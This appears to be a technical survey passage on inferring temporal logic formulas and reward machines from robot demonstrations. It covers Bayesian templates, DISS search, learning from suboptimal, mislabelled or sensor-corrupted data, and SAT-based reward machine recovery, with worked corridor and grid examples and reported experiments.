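Computing $q$ is the slow part, because it means counting the executions that satisfy a formula. The search can skip some of these counts because, if two formulas hold on the same demonstrations and one is stricter, the stricter one has the smaller $q$ and therefore the higher score. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues arranged the candidates in a graph from "false", the strictest, to "true", the loosest. The search starts at the strict end and computes $q$ only when a formula holds on more demonstrations than every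 formula directly before it.

It needed 172 computations of $q$ instead of 930 and took about 95 seconds. The highest-scoring formula was exactly the drying rule. The robot could then use "and" to join this rule to the formula it already had, so it couldn't make up for touching lava by charging sooner, as it could with a Markov reward.

This is good evidence that the score can pick out a rule that depends on history. But the test covered only one rule on one grid, and Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues had written a grammar that could express that rule.

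### When actions can slip

The maximum-entropy model goes wrong when actions have uncertain results. Suppose a robot can take a shortcut that works 10% of the time or a detour that works 90% of the time, and demonstrators succeed 90% of the time. They can only succeed that often by always taking the detour. But a robot that chooses its route at random succeeds half the time, so the model multiplies the probability of every success by 0.9/0.5 and of every failure by 0.1/0.5, whichever route led to it. The model therefore implies that demonstrators take the shortcut 18% of the time and succeed on half of those occasions, even though the shortcut works only 10% of the time.

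Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia fixed this by using maximum causal entropy, in which the demonstrator chooses each action without knowing how chance events will turn out. If $\xi$ is the execution so far and $\xi'$ is the execution after one more step, the model is

$$\pi(a \mid \xi) = e^{Q(\xi,a) - V(\xi)}, \qquad Q(\xi,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[V(\xi')\big], \qquad V(\xi) = \ln \sum_a e^{Q(\xi,a)}.$$

At the end of the episode, $V$ is $\theta$ if the execution satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't. The model calculates earlier values by working backwards from there. It gives better actions higher probabilities when the demonstrator has a choice. For random events, it takes an ordinary average over the outcomes. The learner sets $\theta$ so that the model satisfies the formula as often as the demonstrators did.

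A direct calculation has to cover every possible execution, and there are about a billion of them with four actions, two possible results for each action and ten steps. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia use a data structure called a binary decision diagram to merge the parts of the tree of executions that lead to the same verdicts. The diagram's size grows at most in proportion to the length of the episode. In their test, the diagram for the full task had 577 nodes and took 1.6 seconds to build.

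The test used six demonstrations on an 8 × 8 grid where each move had a 1 in 32 chance of slipping to the left. The task was to reach a charger within ten steps, avoid lava and dry off before charging if wet. One demonstrator kept slipping and failed to dry off in time, but the learner was not told which demonstration had failed. The table gives the logarithm of how much more likely the demonstrations are under each task than under random behaviour:

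| Task | Log-likelihood relative to random behaviour |
|---|---|
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Dry off before charging | −10 |
| Avoid lava and dry off | −2 |
| Reach a charger | 5 |
| Reach a charger and avoid lava | 4 |
| Reach a charger and dry off | 15 |
| All three | 27 |

The true task ranked first despite the failure, and the demonstrations were about 160,000 times as likely under it as under the runner-up. Adding "avoid lava" to "reach a charger" slightly lowers the likelihood, but adding it to "reach a charger and dry off" greatly raises it. A learner that added one rule at a time and kept only improvements could therefore reject a rule that belongs to the task.

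The causal model can even learn from a failed demonstration alone. The original model uses only whether an execution succeeded, so a failure always counts against the task the person was attempting. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia tested both models using only their example in which wind kept the robot from its yellow tile. The original model ranked the true task last, below random behaviour. The causal model, which takes into account what the robot tried to do at each step, rated the true task more than three times as likely as the alternatives.

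Both models still need a list of candidate formulas, and the causal test compared only the seven tasks in the table with random behaviour.

### Templates and Bayesian inference

Another way to limit the candidates is to fix the general form of the formula in advance. Shah, Kamath and colleagues, in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, introduced such a method in 2018 and extended it in the work that included the dinner table. Their formulas join three kinds of clauses with "and":

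- $G\,\tau$: condition $\tau$ always holds, for example "the wrists are clear of the centrepiece".
- $\pi_w \Rightarrow F\,\omega_w$: if sub-goal $w$ applies, the robot eventually completes it. For example, it places the bowl if the meal calls for one.
- $\pi_v \Rightarrow (\neg\omega_w\; U\; \omega_v)$: if sub-goal $v$ applies, the robot doesn't complete $w$ before $v$.

The learner already has the predicates and only has to decide which clauses to include. For a table with eight pieces and one centrepiece, that still leaves about 200 million possible formulas, even if the ordering rules can only form separate chains.

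The template also cannot express some tasks. Its ordering clause forbids visiting B before A, so it can express only the stricter reading of "visit A, then B". It cannot express the drying rule either, because the clause applies only until the first visit to a drying tile. Under "no charging before drying", a robot could visit a drying tile, walk into water and then charge.

#### The prior and the likelihood

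A Bayesian method starts with a probability for each formula, called the prior, and adjusts it using the demonstrations. Shah and colleagues include each "always" and "eventually" clause with a probability of 0.8. They tried three priors for the ordering clauses:

1. All the sub-goals form one chain in a random order.
2. The sub-goals form a random sequence, which is cut after each one with a probability of 0.3. The pieces become separate chains, with no required order between them.
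3. The sub-goals form trees, in which each one must come before everything that branches off it.

Formulas drawn from these priors tend to order many pairs of sub-goals. With eight sub-goals, a formula drawn from the second prior orders about 11 of the 28 pairs on average. The dinner-table task had only three ordered pairs.

The likelihood is how probable the demonstrations are under each formula. As in the fork and spoon example, each extra clause doubles the likelihood of a demonstration that satisfies the whole formula. This is because a formula with $k$ clauses has $2^k$ combinations of true and false clauses, and only one of them satisfies the formula. The method treats all combinations as equally likely, so it needs no model of the environment.

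That convenience has a drawback if, for example, the robot cannot reach the centrepiece. The maximum-entropy score does not increase for a rule against touching it, because random behaviour also obeys the rule. But Shah and colleagues' likelihood doubles with every demonstration, so five demonstrations make the rule look 32 times as probable.

They also tried a likelihood that gives every satisfied formula the same value, regardless of how many clauses it has. It favoured short, uninformative formulas and was worse at recovering the complete task.

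#### What the method recovered

A sampling algorithm draws 10,000 formulas in proportion to their probability, which gives a ranked list of candidates. In one simulated task, an agent had to visit three of five places in a fixed order and the other two at any time, while avoiding threats. With ten or more demonstrations, the true formula was among the five most probable under both priors that could express it. Across two such tasks, inference took 10 minutes on average with 5 demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50.

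When four places had to come in one fixed order, the prior with separate chains eventually recovered the exact formula. The prior with trees did better with few demonstrations but still failed to find the exact formula with 30.

Shah and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that searches through STL formulas of increasing length and needs bad examples as well as good ones. With three clauses, the earlier method took 33 minutes and found none of the required behaviour. With five, it didn't finish within 24 hours.

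On the dinner-table task, the method with the separate-chain prior always ranked the true formula among its five most probable. Shah and colleagues report over 90% similarity between the inferred and true formulas, measured as the number of clauses the two share divided by the number of clauses that appear in either. The true formula has 12 clauses, so a formula that adds "fork before spoon" scores 12/13, or 92%. One that leaves out "small plate before bowl" scores 11/12, also 92%, but a robot using it could set the table wrongly.

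A third test used 24 simulated air-combat missions, each with an expert's verdict on three objectives. Shah and colleagues inferred formulas from failed missions as well as successful ones. They measured predictions on unseen missions by the F1 score, which is 1 when every prediction is right. The formulas scored between 0.67 and 0.88. Neural networks trained on the same missions scored between 0.48 and 0.53, and mostly predicted the most common verdict.

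The formulas also contained rules the objectives didn't need. For the objective "lose no more than 25% of friendly aircraft", the most probable formula required the strike aircraft to release their weapons, because they usually did so in missions that met the objective. People could at least see the extra rule in the formula and remove it.

### Searching without a list of candidates

A template works only if someone knows roughly what kind of rule to expect. In *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (DISS), Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues instead search through automata without fixing the number of nodes. Even with four nodes and four tile colours, there are over 4 billion ways to draw the transitions, although many are equivalent.

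DISS uses the demonstrations to decide which automaton to try next. It starts with a candidate task and works out how a maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator would carry it out. The surprise of a demonstration is minus the logarithm of its probability under that model. The search then repeats these steps:

1. Find a point in a demonstration where changing the value of the alternatives would reduce the surprise.
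2. Generate an execution that follows the demonstration up to that point and then departs from it.
3. Guess that the current candidate is wrong about this execution. If the demonstrator passed up something that looked attractive, label it a failure. If the demonstrator took what looked like a needless risk, label a continuation after the risky move a success.
4. Find small automata that agree with all the guessed labels, and pick one as the next candidate.

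For the robot that the wind pushed into water, the starting candidate is "reach a charger and avoid lava", which makes the detour to a drying tile surprising. DISS tentatively labels the direct route to the charger as a failure, and one of the smallest automata consistent with that label requires the robot to dry off first.

For example, suppose $\theta = 10$, the direct route has a 95% chance of success under the current candidate, and the detour has a 75% chance. Ignoring differences in how many ways there are to continue, the model takes the detour with probability 0.12, for a surprise of 2.1. If the new automaton cuts the direct route's chance of success to 5%, the probability of the detour rises to 0.999 and the surprise falls to nearly zero.

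The guesses may be wrong, so DISS doesn't commit to them. It scores each automaton by adding its surprise to the length of its description, and lower totals are better. The description length is the penalty for complexity that the original maximum-entropy score lacked. An extra node improves the score only if it reduces the surprise by more than it adds to the description. DISS sometimes accepts a worse automaton to avoid getting stuck, and every ten rounds it returns to one of the best found so far.

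#### One and two demonstrations

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues ran two tests on an 8 × 8 grid. In the first, the learner already knew about chargers and lava, and received only the demonstration through water, which was cut off before the robot reached a charger. DISS found a highly probable automaton in fewer than six rounds. In the second, the learner had only the tile colours and two complete demonstrations, one straight to a charger and one through water. The best automata in both tests required the robot to dry off between water and a charger.

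In the second test, DISS also learned that one kind of tile causes permanent failure, which greatly improved its results around the 15th round. The complete runs took about six minutes with one demonstration and nine with two.

DISS found better automata in fewer rounds than two alternatives. One tried automata in order of size. The other was the same as DISS except that it chose the points of departure at random, so its worse results show that looking for surprising choices helps.

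The learned automata still differed from the true one in ways that had no effect within the 15-step horizon. One tile was effectively a dead end within that horizon, so many automata with different rules for what should happen after it scored exactly the same. Those differences could matter on a larger map or with more time.

To help the search, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also removed blank tiles from the guessed examples and merged repeated colours, so that "blue, blue, brown" became "blue, brown". This steers the search away from automata that count, which suits the drying rule but would make it harder to learn a task such as "stay in the water for three steps".

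The basic algorithm also assumes that no two actions have the same effect. If the last action of a good demonstration has a duplicate, DISS may treat the duplicate as an alternative the demonstrator rejected and label the demonstration a failure. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues propose starting with all actions grouped together and separating two only when some candidate task gives them different values.

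### Work since 2025

Researchers still cite the older methods. In a June 2026 review, Tumova and colleagues give the 2018 method of Shah and colleagues as an example of learning LTL from demonstrations. Newer methods change what the learner compares the demonstrations with, or what information it starts with.

#### Comparing with a robot that is trying

Random behaviour is a weak comparison for a long task, because a robot acting at random rarely gets far enough to break the interesting rules. *ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) instead compares the demonstrations with policies that already pursue a known reward. It alternates between two steps. A genetic algorithm looks for a formula that every demonstration satisfies and as many of the robot's own executions as possible violate. Reinforcement learning then trains a new policy to earn as much reward as it can while obeying that formula.

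A robot with a known reward for charging quickly will cut through water to go straight to the charger, so its executions break exactly the rule the demonstrators were following. Once the robot obeys a first guess at that rule, it may find another shortcut, which the next formula has to exclude.

The genetic algorithm builds formulas without a template, chooses numerical thresholds for the predicates and penalises long formulas. Cho and colleagues report fewer violations than earlier constraint-learning methods in four simulated navigation and manipulation tasks, with rewards close to the expert's. They also used a learned formula on a real robot, which had to keep a peg in contact with a shallow hole while inserting it. The formula worked for a tilted hole absent from the demonstrations.

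This approach is much less tolerant of mistakes than the maximum-entropy score. A formula scores 0 if it fails on even one demonstration, so this approach would reject the formula in the earlier table that four of the five demonstrations satisfied. The method can also produce rules that are too strict, because the genetic algorithm tries to exclude every execution of the robot's earlier policies, even if some were acceptable. Someone also has to supply the reward, so the method learns only the constraints.

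#### Different starting points

*Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026) starts from a hand-written safety formula and learns the rest of the task from demonstrations, along with the demonstrator's preferences about how to do it. The safety formula also rules out the trivial answer that accepts everything. The robot then computes a strategy that is guaranteed to complete the learned task whatever its surroundings do. This guarantee doesn't help if the learner has inferred the wrong task.

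*LATMOS* (2025) learns an automaton from sequences of observations. Unlike DISS, which needs the tile colours, it doesn't require anyone to specify in advance which inputs the automaton should respond to.

*Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025) shows how to learn formulas about probabilities from complete models of good and bad random behaviour instead of single executions. The method is useful for describing how a policy behaves, but a few demonstrations are rarely enough to build the models it needs.

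All these methods require the predicates in each recording to be correct. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) drops that requirement, but its method needs failed executions as well as successful ones.

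## Inferring a formula from inefficient or wrongly recorded demonstrations

A demonstration of the corridor task can be faulty in three ways. The person may complete the task by a roundabout route, such as by visiting B, then A, then B again. Someone may mislabel an execution, such as by counting "B, then A" as a success. Or the record may be wrong because the sensor at A failed to fire or fired when the robot was somewhere else. The original maximum-entropy score allows for some failures among the demonstrations, but it assumes every record is correct and does not distinguish roundabout successes from direct ones.

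### Roundabout routes

In *Learning temporal logic formulas from suboptimal demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021) give the fullest account of a method they first published in 2020. They assume that the demonstrator completes the task and keeps a quantity such as distance travelled within a known factor of its lowest possible value.

The first use of this assumption is to locate the regions where the predicates hold. Suppose a robot travels from (0, 0) to (4, 0) in two steps, and its cost is the sum of the squared step lengths. Stopping halfway at (2, 0) would cost 8, but the demonstrator stops at (2, 1), which costs 10. A slightly lower stop would have been cheaper, so something must have ruled it out. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a standard test for whether a path is locally optimal, make this precise. For a cost $c$ and a constraint $g \le 0$, they require

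$$\nabla c + \lambda \nabla g = 0, \qquad \lambda \ge 0, \qquad \lambda g = 0.$$

Here $\nabla c$ is (0, 4). If the robot has to enter a region whose lower edge is at height $h$, the constraint on its height $y$ is $g = h - y \le 0$, and $\nabla g$ is (0, −1). The first condition gives $\lambda = 4$, and the last then gives $h = 1$. An obstacle with its top edge at height 1 would produce the same equations, so we can't tell from this demonstration whether the robot had to enter a region above that height or avoid an obstacle below it.

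Human demonstrations rarely satisfy these conditions exactly, so the solver looks for the regions that come closest to satisfying them. Chou and colleagues warn that a very inefficient demonstrator can make the learned regions inaccurate.

#### Looking for a cheaper path

Local optimality can't identify the formula, because "true" still fits every demonstration. The method therefore searches for cheaper paths:

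1. Propose a formula of the current size that every demonstration satisfies.
2. For each demonstration, look for a path that satisfies the formula and costs less than the demonstration's cost divided by $1 + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the allowance for inefficiency.
3. If there is such a path, reject the formula, since the demonstrator would have taken something like that path. Keep the path as an example of failure and return to step 1.
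4. If no formula of this size is left, allow one more node in the formula's syntax tree.

In the corridor, with each move costing 1, the cheapest paths are as follows:

| Candidate | Cheapest from M | Cheapest from B |
|---|---|---|
| Anything at all ("true") | 0 | 0 |
| Visit A | 1 | 2 |
| Visit A and B in either order | 3 | 2 |
| Visit A, then B | 3 | 4 |

A perfect three-move demonstration from M can't rule out "either order", which also takes three moves. Suppose someone starts at B, bumps into the wall and then completes the task, taking five moves in total. With $\delta = 0$, the method would reject the correct formula, because a four-move path satisfies it. With $\delta = 0.25$, the threshold is 4, so the method keeps the correct formula and rejects "either order". Any $\delta$ from 0.25 to just under 1.5 gives the same result. At 1.5, the threshold falls to 2 and the method keeps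 "either order" as well.

Chou and colleagues expect inefficient demonstrations to affect the formula less than the regions, because many formulas share the same lowest cost, which leaves only a few cost levels to tell apart.

The test can reject a formula that is too loose but not one that is too strict. Every path that satisfies a stricter formula also satisfies the true one, so none can be efficient enough to get the stricter formula rejected. Only the preference for short formulas protects against unnecessary rules. Chou and colleagues prove that the method returns the shortest formula consistent with the demonstrations if the path search never misses a more efficient path. For complicated robots they use a faster search that can miss one, so a formula that is too loose may also survive.

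To save time, they add a check that doesn't need a path search. If dropping a visit would make the demonstrated path more efficient, the formula must require that visit. This check rejects "visit A or B" when the demonstrator went out of the way to visit both, but it can't reject "visit both in either order", because dropping either visit would violate that formula.

#### Estimating the inefficiency and the cost

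To choose $\delta$, Chou and colleagues suggest having the demonstrator repeat the task and fitting a Weibull distribution to the costs to estimate the lowest possible cost. In a simulated test with 25 repetitions, the best one cost 3.274 and the true minimum was 3.25. After a cautious adjustment, the estimated minimum was 3.248, which gave a $\delta$ of 0.008, just above the true value of 0.007. It is safer to overestimate $\delta$, since too small a value can eliminate the correct formula. The method depends on the costs varying randomly. If a person takes the same detour every time, the costs will cluster well above the true minimum and $\delta$ will come out too small.

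The demonstrator's cost function may also be unknown, for example if nobody knows how much the demonstrator minds sharp turns compared with distance. The optimality conditions can then include the cost weights as unknowns. The search for lower-cost paths needs fixed weights, so the method picks weights that fit, looks for a formula, and tries other weights if it finds none. Chou and colleagues note that this process may never finish. For tasks that involve visiting several places in any order, the quick check is enough, and the method can find the formula, regions and weights together.

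#### Experiments with arms and a quadrotor

| Experiment | Demonstrations | What the method had to learn | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated arm serving a drink | 2 | Formula, with small corrections to the regions | 3 rounds of 30 minutes |
| Simulated quadrotor inspecting a building | 4 | Formula, regions and cost weights | 44 minutes |
| Physical Kuka arm delivering groceries | 1 | Formula | 5 minutes |

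The simulated arm had to press a button on a tap to fill a cup, pick up the cup and take it to a customer, keeping it upright on the way. A person gave both demonstrations in virtual reality. With $\delta$ set to 0.7, a path counted against a formula only if its cost was less than 59% of the demonstration's. The first two candidate formulas allowed the arm to press the button and pick up the cup in either order. The third was exactly right, and left out two irrelevant predicates even though both demonstrations passed through the region for one of them.

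The quadrotor had to visit three regions without hitting a building. From one demonstration, the method confused the building with one of the regions to visit. From two, it recovered the correct formula, and from all four it also recovered the regions and cost weights exactly. These demonstrations minimised a cost of the same form as the method assumed, but demonstrations from real pilots might not.

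The physical arm's task was to put a can of soup in a box, deliver the box upright, and then put a packet of crackers in a second box. The scene had 15 predicates, nine of them irrelevant. The method rejected 13 formulas before returning the correct one. Two of the rejected formulas required the arm to pass close to a mustard bottle, which had been in the demonstrator's way. The robot then planned the delivery in a real room with different furniture and object positions, using a depth camera to find the objects. Chou and colleagues show it completing the delivery but report no success rate.

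The researchers helped the search considerably in this last experiment. They defined a new operator for the task, meaning roughly "$\psi$ happens at some point, and $\varphi$ holds whenever it does". They allowed the search four copies of it, four of "and", one sequencing operator and one "eventually". The correct formula uses all of these except "eventually". Adding the mustard bottle to the correct formula would have taken a fifth "and", which the limit ruled out. The experiment shows that one demonstration can be enough to assemble the right formula from well-chosen parts, though choosing those parts would be harder for someone who doesn't know the formula.

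Chou and colleagues compared their method directly with TeLEx, a 2019 method that looks for the STL formula that successful demonstrations satisfy most tightly, but only on a toy problem. Both methods were given the form of the formula. Chou and colleagues' method recovered the region the robot had to visit, whereas TeLEx found different regions depending on where its search started. TeLEx doesn't use the demonstrator's preference for a short path, and in this problem the detour from the shortest path was the main evidence of where the region was.

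If the formula is already known, another option is to correct the demonstrations. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Temporal Behavior Tree-Guided Trajectory Repair* (2026) describes a method that repairs inefficient executions to fit a temporal specification and then trains a policy on them.

### Executions in the wrong class

Chou and colleagues consider only formulas that every demonstration satisfies, so a single failure recorded as a success can eliminate the correct formula. They leave this problem to future work. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties from Noisy Data* (Gaglione, Neider and colleagues, 2021) addresses it for a learner that has both successes and failures. The user sets the maximum share $\kappa$ of executions that the formula may misclassify, and the method finds the smallest LTL formula within that limit.

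A learner that makes no allowance for errors must find a formula that fits the wrong labels too. If no execution is labeled both a success and a failure, it can always do this by listing a difference between each success and each failure. But such a formula is huge and contains little information about the task.

The method translates the search into a MaxSAT problem, in which the solver must meet every hard condition and meets as many soft ones as it can. The hard conditions ensure that the formula is well formed and is evaluated correctly on each execution. The soft conditions are that the formula classifies each execution correctly. The method starts with formulas of size 1 and increases the size until the error is at most $\kappa$. The 2025 survey *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* suggests that almost all learners based on constraint solvers could be extended in the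 same way.

Gaglione and colleagues tested the method on 148 sets of executions generated from common formulas, first with correct labels and then with 5% of the labels flipped:

| Errors allowed | Timed out, correct labels | Timed out, 5% wrong | Average formula size, correct labels | Average formula size, 5% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (earlier exact method) | 36 of 148 | 124 of 148 | 3.76 | 5.96 |
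| Up to 5% | 27 of 148 | 87 of 148 | 2.86 | 2.95 |

Allowing errors helped, but with wrong labels the method still ran out of time on more than half of the sets. Allowing errors also led to smaller formulas when all the labels were correct, which suggests that the method sometimes dropped part of the true formula because it was allowed some errors.

A learner that tolerates labelling mistakes can miss a rule that is rarely broken. Suppose it has 50 successes and 50 failures on the coloured grid, and only four of the failures come from charging while wet. With $\kappa = 0.05$ it is allowed to misclassify up to five executions, so it can leave out the drying rule and treat those four failures as labelling mistakes.

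Unequal classes cause a similar problem. Gaglione and colleagues give the example of one success and 99 failures, where "false" is an acceptable answer if the learner may misclassify 10%. If the numbers were reversed, "true" would be acceptable. Their variant that builds a decision tree from small formulas prevents this by giving each class half of the total weight.

More accurate formulas can also take much longer to compute. In *Learning Temporal Logic Properties*, Gaglione, Roy and colleagues (2022) used the same approach to find STL formulas for the strategies of a simulated pushing robot. For one strategy, a formula of size 2 took 37 seconds to find and misclassified 58 of 300 executions, but a formula of size 3 took 38 minutes and still misclassified 47.

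### Events that the sensors missed or invented

If the sensor at A doesn't fire, a successful trip through the corridor has the labels $\varnothing, \varnothing, \varnothing, \{B\}$. A failed trip that missed A can have the same record. Allowing misclassification lets the learner misclassify one of the two trips, but it doesn't account for the possibility that the robot visited A undetected.

Fahim and colleagues replace each record with the set of all records that differ from it by at most $k$ changes, where a change adds or removes one predicate at one step. Their example is the two-step record $\{a\}\{b\}$. With $k = 1$, there are five possible originals:

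- $\{a\}\{b\}$, if the record is correct;
- $\varnothing\{b\}$, if the sensor invented $a$ at the first step;
- $\{a,b\}\{b\}$, if it missed $b$ at the first step;
- $\{a\}\{a,b\}$, if it missed $a$ at the second step;
- $\{a\}\varnothing$, if it invented $b$ at the second step.

The formula must be true of at least one record in the set if the execution succeeded, and false of at least one if it failed. The solver chooses which records to use while it looks for the smallest formula, and it may leave a share $\kappa$ of the sets unexplained. In the corridor, it can add the missing A to the successful trip and leave the failed one unchanged.

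A larger $k$ makes the set more likely to contain what really happened, but it also makes more wrong formulas acceptable. The record $\{a\}\{b\}$ satisfies none of "always $a$", "never $a$", "always $b$" and "never $b$". With $k = 1$, all four become acceptable explanations of a success. With $k = 4$, the set contains every possible two-step record, so the demonstration can't rule out any formula that a two-step execution could satisfy.

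The sets also grow quickly with $k$. A record with ten steps and three predicates has 31 possible originals for $k = 1$, 466 for $k = 2$ and 31,931 for $k = 4$.

#### How close the formulas came

Fahim and colleagues compared their method with Gaglione and colleagues' method. They also made a modified version of the earlier method that, like their own, lets the user require certain predicates to appear in the formula. That version is the fairer comparison. The table shows the six common patterns they tested:

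| True formula | Modified earlier method | Fahim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| $G(b \Rightarrow Ga)$ | $b \Rightarrow Ga$ | $G(b \Rightarrow a)$ |
| $Fb \Rightarrow (\neg a\, U\, b)$ | $(a \Rightarrow b)\, U\, b$ | $\neg a\, U\, b$ |
| $G\neg a$ | $\neg a$ | $\neg a$ |
| $G\neg a \vee F(a \wedge Fb)$ | $b \Rightarrow Xa$ | $(b \Rightarrow a)\, U\, a$ |
| $Fa$ | $a$ | $a$ |
| $Fb \Rightarrow (a\, U\, b)$ | $a\, U\, b$ | $a\, U\, b$ |

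Neither method recovered any of the formulas exactly. Fahim and colleagues credit theirs with recovering part of the temporal structure in five of the six cases, but two of its formulas contain no temporal operator. In four cases, the two methods found the same formula or an equivalent one. (The formulas in the second row look different, but both mean that $b$ happens and $a$ doesn't happen before it.)

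The fourth row is the closest to the corridor task, because it requires $b$ to follow $a$ if $a$ ever happens. The new method's formula means that $a$ happens and $b$ doesn't happen before $a$. It doesn't require $b$ to happen, so a robot following it could stop at the first sub-goal.

In a second test, the true rule was that if a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning is on at the next step. In three of four trials, the new method found "whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied", which reverses the rule and leaves out the temperature. The modified earlier method found the same formula once and three other wrong formulas. The new method took between 6.5 and 73 seconds, 7 to 87 times as long as the modified earlier method.

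Fahim and colleagues call their results preliminary and plan to develop a formal measure of how close two formulas are. For now, the evidence that their formulas are closer to the true ones is weak. The large allowances for unexplained sets, from 14% to 25%, may also have led to formulas that were too simple.

Information about the sensors could narrow the sets. If a sensor sometimes misses events but never reports false ones, the record $\{a\}\{b\}$ has only three possible originals instead of five. Error rates can also guide the choice of $k$. With ten steps, three predicates and a 1% chance of error in each reading, 96% of records contain at most one error. Raising $k$ from 1 to 2 would cover nearly all the rest, but each set would be 15 times as large.

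## Recovering a reward machine from the demonstrator's behaviour

People's choices during a task can reveal how far they think it has progressed, even if nobody has labelled the execution a success or a failure. Suppose someone in the corridor keeps walking after finishing the task. At M, this person goes left at first, goes right after visiting A, and has no preference after visiting B too. The cell is the same each time, so the change must come from something the person remembers.

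Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, use such changes to infer a reward machine. They assume a maximum-entropy demonstrator who knows the machine's current node. The learner knows the environment and its labels, but sees neither the nodes nor the rewards. It can only record how often the demonstrator takes action $a$ in state $s$ after a sequence of labels $\sigma$. If $u(\sigma)$ is the node that the machine reaches after $\sigma$, then

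$$\pi(a \mid s, \sigma) = \pi_{\text{node}}(a \mid s, u(\sigma)).$$

The history affects the demonstrator's choice only through the node. So if the demonstrator has different action probabilities in the same state after two histories, those histories must lead to different nodes. In the corridor, the histories "M", "M, A, M" and "M, A, M, B, M" all end at M, but the demonstrator behaves differently after each, so the machine needs at least three nodes.

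Two histories that lead to the same behaviour may lead to different nodes, because a person can have the same preferences at two stages of a task. Inferring nodes from behaviour assumes that the node is the demonstrator's only memory. If people grow tired and start taking shortcuts, the learner will add nodes to explain the change.

The recovered machine also depends on when the recordings stop. If every recording of the corridor ends as soon as the robot reaches B, the third history never occurs and two nodes are enough. The resulting machine could give the reward again on every later visit to B and still be consistent with every recording.

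### From pairs of histories to a machine

Shehab and colleagues give the pairs to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. One variable $b_{ikj}$ states whether label $k$ moves the machine from node $i$ to node $j$. The conditions are:

- Each node has exactly one transition for each label.
- If two histories lead to different behaviour in the same state, following their labels from the initial node must end at different nodes.
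- If a label moves the machine into a node, the same label keeps it there.

The last condition is optional. It lets the learner merge repeated labels, as DISS does, but it rules out tasks that count steps.

The solver starts with one node and adds another whenever no machine of the current size fits. In the corridor, it finds no fit with one or two nodes. With three nodes, there are 19,683 ways to draw the transitions. Given the demonstrator's probabilities after all 127 histories of up to six moves, the only machines that fit are the true one and a copy with the names of the second and third nodes swapped.

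#### Fitting the reward values

Once the transitions are fixed, the learner can form the product process and assign the demonstrator's probabilities to each state-node pair. Finding the rewards is then an ordinary inverse reinforcement learning problem, except that the reward may depend only on the node and the next label.

The solution is still not unique. These two sets of rewards lead to exactly the same behaviour in the corridor when $\gamma = 0.9$:

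| Event | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching A for the first time | 0 | 0.9 |
| Each move while still waiting for B | 0 | −0.1 |
| Reaching B after A | 1 | 0 |

The quickest solution has a return of 0.81 under both machines. Under the second, it earns 0.9 at A and loses $0.9 \times 0.1$ going back through M. Each other execution that finishes the task, or runs forever without finishing, also has equal returns under the two machines. The first machine rewards only B and the second only A, so we can't infer from the learned rewards how much the demonstrator values each sub-goal.

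Shehab and colleagues call two machines policy-equivalent in an environment if their optimal policies have the same action probabilities after every history that can occur there. No amount of behaviour from that environment can distinguish such machines, so the learner looks for one with the fewest nodes. Policy-equivalent machines may still lead to different behaviour in other environments, because the original environment may never trigger some of their transitions.

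#### Patrolling rooms and stacking blocks

In the main example, a robot has to patrol four rooms in a fixed order on a 4 × 4 grid, where it sometimes slips into a neighbouring cell. It earns 1 each time it completes a round. The other examples add a hallway between the rooms, or involve stacking three coloured blocks in a sequence of configurations:

| Task | States | Length of history used | Result |
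|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol four rooms | 16 | 6 | True machine |
| Patrol with a hallway | 9 | 9 | True machine |
| Stack blocks in three configurations in order | 60 | 9 | True machine |
| Stack blocks in two configurations, avoiding another | 60 | 8 | Over 1,000 machines with four nodes, and a smaller one with three |

The hallway requires longer histories because the robot has to pass through it between rooms. Reaching the last node takes the labels A, H, B, H, C instead of A, B, C. In the first patrol task, the condition about repeated labels cut the number of pairs from 168,341 to 7,264 and the solver's time from 7 seconds to less than 1.

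In the last task, the true machine has separate nodes for success and failure. Success earns 1 at every later step, while the forbidden configuration earns 0.2 once and then nothing. After either event, the demonstrator cannot affect the reward and so acts at random. Because the behaviour is the same in both cases, a smaller machine can represent them with one node. Someone reading that machine would have to compare the rewards for entering the node to tell success from failure.

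### How long the histories have to be

A demonstrator's behaviour might change only after a very long history, so it isn't obvious that a learner can ever stop looking. Shehab and colleagues prove that it can. If the environment has $|\mathcal{S}|$ states and the true machine has at most $u_{\max}$ nodes, histories of length

$$|\mathcal{S}| \times u_{\max}^2$$

are sufficient. This is 27 for the corridor, with three cells and at most three nodes, and 256 for the patrol task, with 16 states and at most four nodes.

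When the true machine and a candidate run side by side in the corridor, the cell, the true node and the candidate's node have at most $3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ combinations. A history longer than 27 labels must repeat a combination, and cutting out the loop between the two occurrences doesn't change the combination it ends in. Repeating this shortens any history to at most 27 labels. So if a pair of long histories contradicts the candidate, a pair of short ones does too.

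The bound can be much higher than necessary. The patrol task needed histories of length 6 instead of 256, and the corridor needs histories of length 7, including the starting label, instead of 27. The difference matters because the corridor has about 67 million histories of length 27 but only 64 of length 7. The learner can stop early if all the machines that still fit differ only in their node names.

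### Learning the labels too

*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, which the same three researchers published in April 2026, drops the assumption that the labels are known. The learner compares sequences of states instead of sequences of labels. Extra variables in the SAT problem represent each state's label, so the solver finds the labels and transitions together. The sufficient length is unchanged.

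They tested this on two 4 × 4 grids with histories of length 9. In the first, a warehouse robot had to go back and forth between a pickup point and a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. The solver gave each of these three places its own label and grouped all the other cells under a fourth. In the second, the patrol task, it recovered the four rooms as well as the machine. The label names are arbitrary, so a person still has to look at the grid to see which label means "danger zone".

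Longer histories quickly fill the computer's memory. At length 9, the patrol task already had 382,000 state sequences and 414 million pairs with different behaviour, which took up about 25 gigabytes.

#### Choosing which histories to ask about

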